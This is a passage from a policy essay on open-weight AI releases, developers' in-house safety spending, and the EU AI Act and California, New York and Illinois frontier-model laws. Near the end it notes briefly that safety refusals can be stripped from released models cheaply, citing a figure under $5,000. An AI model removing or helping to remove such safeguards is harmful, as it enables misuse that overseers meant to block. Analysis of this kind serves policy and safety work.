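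Most of this work protects paying businesses that use Mistral's services. A person who downloads Mistral 7B and runs it alone gets none of it by default. Mistral's models have done poorly in outside safety tests, which is consistent with the company investing more in filters for its customers than in refusals built into the models for everyone, but the results don't reveal its budget. Mistral has done at least some work on the models themselves. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026), the company reports building in resistance to attempts to override a deployer's instructions.

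Mistral, Meta and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among 16 organizations that promised in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked their progress against a deadline of February 10, 2025. It found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. It gave no company a grade above B-minus and gave six an F. Openness is unlikely to explain Mistral's failure, because many companies fell short, including developers of closed models.

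METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed Meta among the twelve companies with published policies. Meta and Mistral make the same case for openness, but they have made different commitments about their own work. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, while Meta had declined to do so as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

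### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

The evidence about Chinese developers covers what they published, which is a poor guide to how many safety staff they employed. Dombrowski and colleagues found in mid-2025 that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1, but a version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* that September included one. In Alibaba's short evaluation, Qwen 2.5 rarely complied with harmful requests, but the company apparently hadn't tried to defeat the model's safeguards. Neither company was among the original 16 signatories of the 2024 commitments.

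Z.ai increased its own safety effort by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, at a time when outsiders were already paying close attention to its models. Z.ai competes partly by releasing models quickly, which is a strong alternative explanation for any low safety spending there.

### Competition, cost and reorganization

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it cut a well-known safety team while its leading models were closed. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the 20%.

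At the time, OpenAI hadn't published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. People who downloaded weights couldn't have taken over the Superalignment team's work, so something else must explain the cut. Leike's account suggests the cause was competition over products, which Meta also faced. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders can also test closed models by prompting them. OpenAI's cut shows that a developer can reduce safety work without being influenced by openness, though openness may still have influenced Meta's cut.

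Competition is also the best-documented explanation for Meta's cuts. NPR's report on automated reviews described Meta's push to move faster as it competed with TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others. Meta had reorganized its AI teams that May to speed up new products, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Wang said the October cuts were meant to speed up decisions.

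A shortage of money is a much less plausible explanation. If each of the 600 jobs cost Meta $500,000 a year, cutting them all would save $300 million, or about 0.4% of the $72 billion that Nusca says Meta planned to invest in AI in 2025. Cost could matter more at Mistral, which has far less money. Cost could also have influenced the cuts to Meta's risk teams, because automation lets a company do the same number of reviews with fewer people.

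Frequent reorganizations make each safety-team cut harder to interpret. In May 2026 Meta reassigned 7,000 workers to AI-related jobs and planned job cuts for the same week, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Its personnel chief described the new structure as "flatter," with smaller teams. When a company moves this many people, a safety team can disappear while its members continue the same work, or it can keep its name but lose most of its staff.

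These explanations are compatible with crowding out. A manager who has to save time may first cut the tasks somebody else seems to be doing, and then truthfully give speed as the reason. So even a complete set of honest memos might not settle the question.

### The data that would identify crowding out

A useful record would show, for each release, how many people worked on safety and for how long, how much computing power they used for safety training and testing, and when the developer decided whether to publish the weights. It would need to cover several releases before and after a change in openness and include the outside safety work on each model.

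Comparing a developer only with its own past can mislead. In the made-up example below, two companies have the same number of safety staff for one release, and then one of them starts publishing its weights.

| | Safety staff before | Safety staff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that starts publishing weights | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Company that stays closed | 100 | 130 | +30 |

The first company cut ten people, but if it would otherwise have grown like its competitor, it has 40 fewer than it would have had. That gap reflects every effect of openness, including the effect of outside work. If 25 of the 40 would have monitored users on a service that the company no longer runs, outside testing didn't replace them. Crowding out can then explain at most 15 of the missing positions, assuming that openness didn't also create new safety work.

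To measure how outside testing affects developers' own safety work, researchers would have to compare open models that received different amounts of it. This is difficult because testers choose the most capable models, which probably also get the most attention from their own developers. Outside testing and developers' own work would then rise together even if each hour of outside testing caused the developer to do less. Researchers could measure the effect better if outside testing changed for a reason unrelated to the models, for example if a government institute lost its funding and stopped testing some developers' releases.

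The figures for computing power need similar care, because safety's share can fall even when spending on it doesn't. If a developer spends $1 million on computing for safety for each of two successive releases, while training costs rise from $50 million to $100 million, safety spending falls from 2% to 1% of training costs. Whether $1 million is still enough depends on how much more dangerous the second model is.

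Meta has the most useful history for this purpose. It published the weights of its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed, and then released an open version of a later Muse Spark. To compare its open and closed models fairly, Meta would have to count the safety work that the open version inherited. Suppose the closed version took 50 staff-months of safety work and preparing it for open release took another five. If Meta counted only those five, the open version would appear to have received 90% less safety work than the closed one, when it had actually received 10% more.

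## Whether the law lets openness replace a developer's duties

Lawmakers have also had to decide how much of a developer's work openness can replace. If they excuse developers from a duty because they publish their weights, they accept that publication partly replaces that duty. The EU's AI Act makes this exception for some documentation duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and none of them includes such an exception.

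### What the EU exemption covers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. The table is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
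|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results | Excused | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Excused | Required |
| Adopt a policy for obeying copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
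| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Not a duty for ordinary models, open or closed | Required |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks | Not a duty for ordinary models, open or closed | Required |

The European Commission (2025) took its two reasons for the exemption from the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Open models can help research and the economy, and they count as highly transparent if the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are all public. The copyright and training-content duties remain because publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about either.

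The same objection applies to the developer's own tests. The weights let other people run new tests, but don't show which tests the developer ran or what it found. The exemption excuses developers from recording this kind of information for regulators, even though openness doesn't supply it.

To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A license doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires services with many users to get separate permission. Meta's licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so those models wouldn't qualify under the Commission's reading. Developers can still qualify if they add proportionate safety restrictions or verify who their users are.

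A developer can't claim the exemption if people can get the model only through its own paid or ad-supported site, but it can sell optional support or premium versions. None of the main conditions depends on the developer's size, so a multinational can use the exemption as easily as a group of volunteers.

### Above the systemic-risk line

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Excluding these models fits the reason for the exemption. Publishing weights can make a model more transparent, but somebody still has to test it and reduce its risks, preferably before the weights are published.

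Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, and one of its commitments comes close to requiring in-house safety investment. Developers must give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Volunteers' work wouldn't meet this commitment, because the commitment concerns the developer's own resources. But it calls only for "appropriate" resources, which leaves a lot of room to argue about how much is enough.

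The code is also voluntary. Mistral signed it, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how else it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a recall, though that wouldn't reach copies people have already downloaded. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

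Outsiders also have a formal role in enforcement. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, described separate complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on a model. A tester who finds that a developer has neglected its duties can therefore take the evidence to a regulator. If the regulator acts on it, the developer has to respond, so outside testing gives developers a reason to spend more on safety.

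### Three state laws without an exemption

The three state laws cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). On December 5, 2026, only California's law was in force.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
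|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Exception for open weights | None | None | None |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Required from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

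California's *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) has exceptions only for university research and a state research consortium.

An outside community can't perform these duties for a developer. The developer has to explain in its framework how the company itself measures danger and decides whether to release a model. All three laws also require the framework to cover the use of outside testers, so a developer could include community testing in its plan. But a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outsiders took part, by the day it deploys the model, so people who wait for the weights are too late to contribute to that summary.

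Members of the public can report incidents to the state, but the developer still has to file its own reports. Openness makes this duty lighter in practice, because the deadline starts only when the developer learns of an incident, and a developer whose model runs on private machines will learn of fewer. Developers also don't have to describe in the framework how they secure published weights, because that requirement covers only "unreleased" weights.

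Illinois has the strongest requirement for outside safety work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give that auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks the company's compliance and internal controls, which a volunteer with a copy of the weights couldn't do. The audit adds to the developer's costs. An early draft of California's law would have required audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators dropped the requirement.

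The state laws also limit the common defense that an open release adds little risk because comparable models already give the same help. The laws exclude information from "catastrophic risk" if people can get it in a similar form elsewhere, but not if the other source is a general AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion for weapons advice available only from another company's open-weight model.

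None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety or spending. Each developer has to follow a framework it writes itself, which gives it a reason to promise less. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with disclosure on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Who is responsible for a derivative

Under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the original training used $50 million of computing, the threshold would be about $16.7 million at the same prices. By comparison, Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for less than $5,000.

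Under that guide, people who remove refusals from a model don't become responsible for it as developers. But the guide is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that such a change is significant, because removing refusals could greatly increase a model's risk at very little cost.

The Commission set the one-third guide because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the model's systemic risk. This suggests, though the guidelines don't state it outright, that the developer of a high-risk model should plan for smaller, predictable modifications, including the removal of refusals. If regulators take that view, a developer would have to test its model without refusals before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

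A developer whose modification passes the threshold has to document only its own changes if the original model had no systemic risk. If the original had systemic risk, the developer must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

California's and New York's laws also exclude nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, because a person becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ calculations of their own. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. The company could blame whoever removed the model's refusals, but it would still have to publish its framework and report the incident.

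### Which open-weight developers fall outside

The state laws have no exemption for open-weight models, but their size thresholds exclude many of them. As of July 2026, only a handful of models had passed the 10²⁶ threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cited projections of about 30 by 2027.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight in use for each token, a small piece of text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the EU's threshold after about 40 trillion tokens and the states' threshold after about 400 trillion. Training on tasks after the main run adds to this count of calculations, but a model of this design could still be subject to the EU's strictest rules and fall outside all three state laws.

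DeepSeek's R1 was probably below both thresholds. Its base model uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the states'. The EU's count excludes the computing used to train any larger "parent" model whose answers the new model learned from, so a capable model can stay under the threshold.

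Meta easily passes the revenue threshold, while the nonprofit Ai2 isn't subject to the heaviest state duties. Mistral, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are harder to classify without their revenue and training totals. Being based abroad doesn't exempt them, because the state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring. But collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

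A developer can also avoid the EU's duties by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes responsible for the model.

### Who bears the cost

The case for exemptions is strongest for small projects. If compliance costs $500,000, that is 5% of a $10 million budget but 0.0007% of the $72 billion that Meta planned to invest in AI in 2025. Even working out which rules apply takes effort, and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, was written to help developers do this.

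Critics object that exemptions reward companies for passing costs to others. If a developer saves $200,000 by not documenting its model, and 1,000 businesses then spend $5,000 each to work out the missing information, those businesses spend $5 million in total. The EU limits this problem by requiring developers to publish information on a model's capabilities and limitations, but businesses may still have to repeat tests the developer has already done.

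An exemption based on size answers much of this objection, because it protects small projects without rewarding large companies for publishing weights. California's legislature took this approach and said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that these companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further laws.

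### Have these duties changed an open release?

No public case clearly shows a legal duty changing what a developer did before it published a model's weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the EU's rules began to apply, but it had tested the model against its own safety framework, and the EU couldn't impose fines for another year. Z.ai cited cybersecurity risk, not a law, when it delayed GLM-5.3.

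Meta published a new safety framework in April 2026, after California's law took effect. But Meta had already promised in 2024 to publish one, and California's legislature noted that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily. The law may have kept Meta from abandoning the practice, but that effect would be hard to observe. The law probably doesn't require the full report Meta promised for Muse Spark Open, because developers can put the required information in a model card.

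Constantin linked Meta's indecision about releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 to the limit on the EU's open-source exemption. But that limit gives Meta little reason to choose either way, because a model with systemic risk carries the same duties whether it is open or closed.

Enforcement is too recent to have produced much evidence. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

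Illinois's audits could provide better evidence, because developers will have to publish redacted reports assessing their internal controls. Several years of reports might show whether a company strengthened its own safety work before an open release. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years, which could block the audits before the first one takes place.
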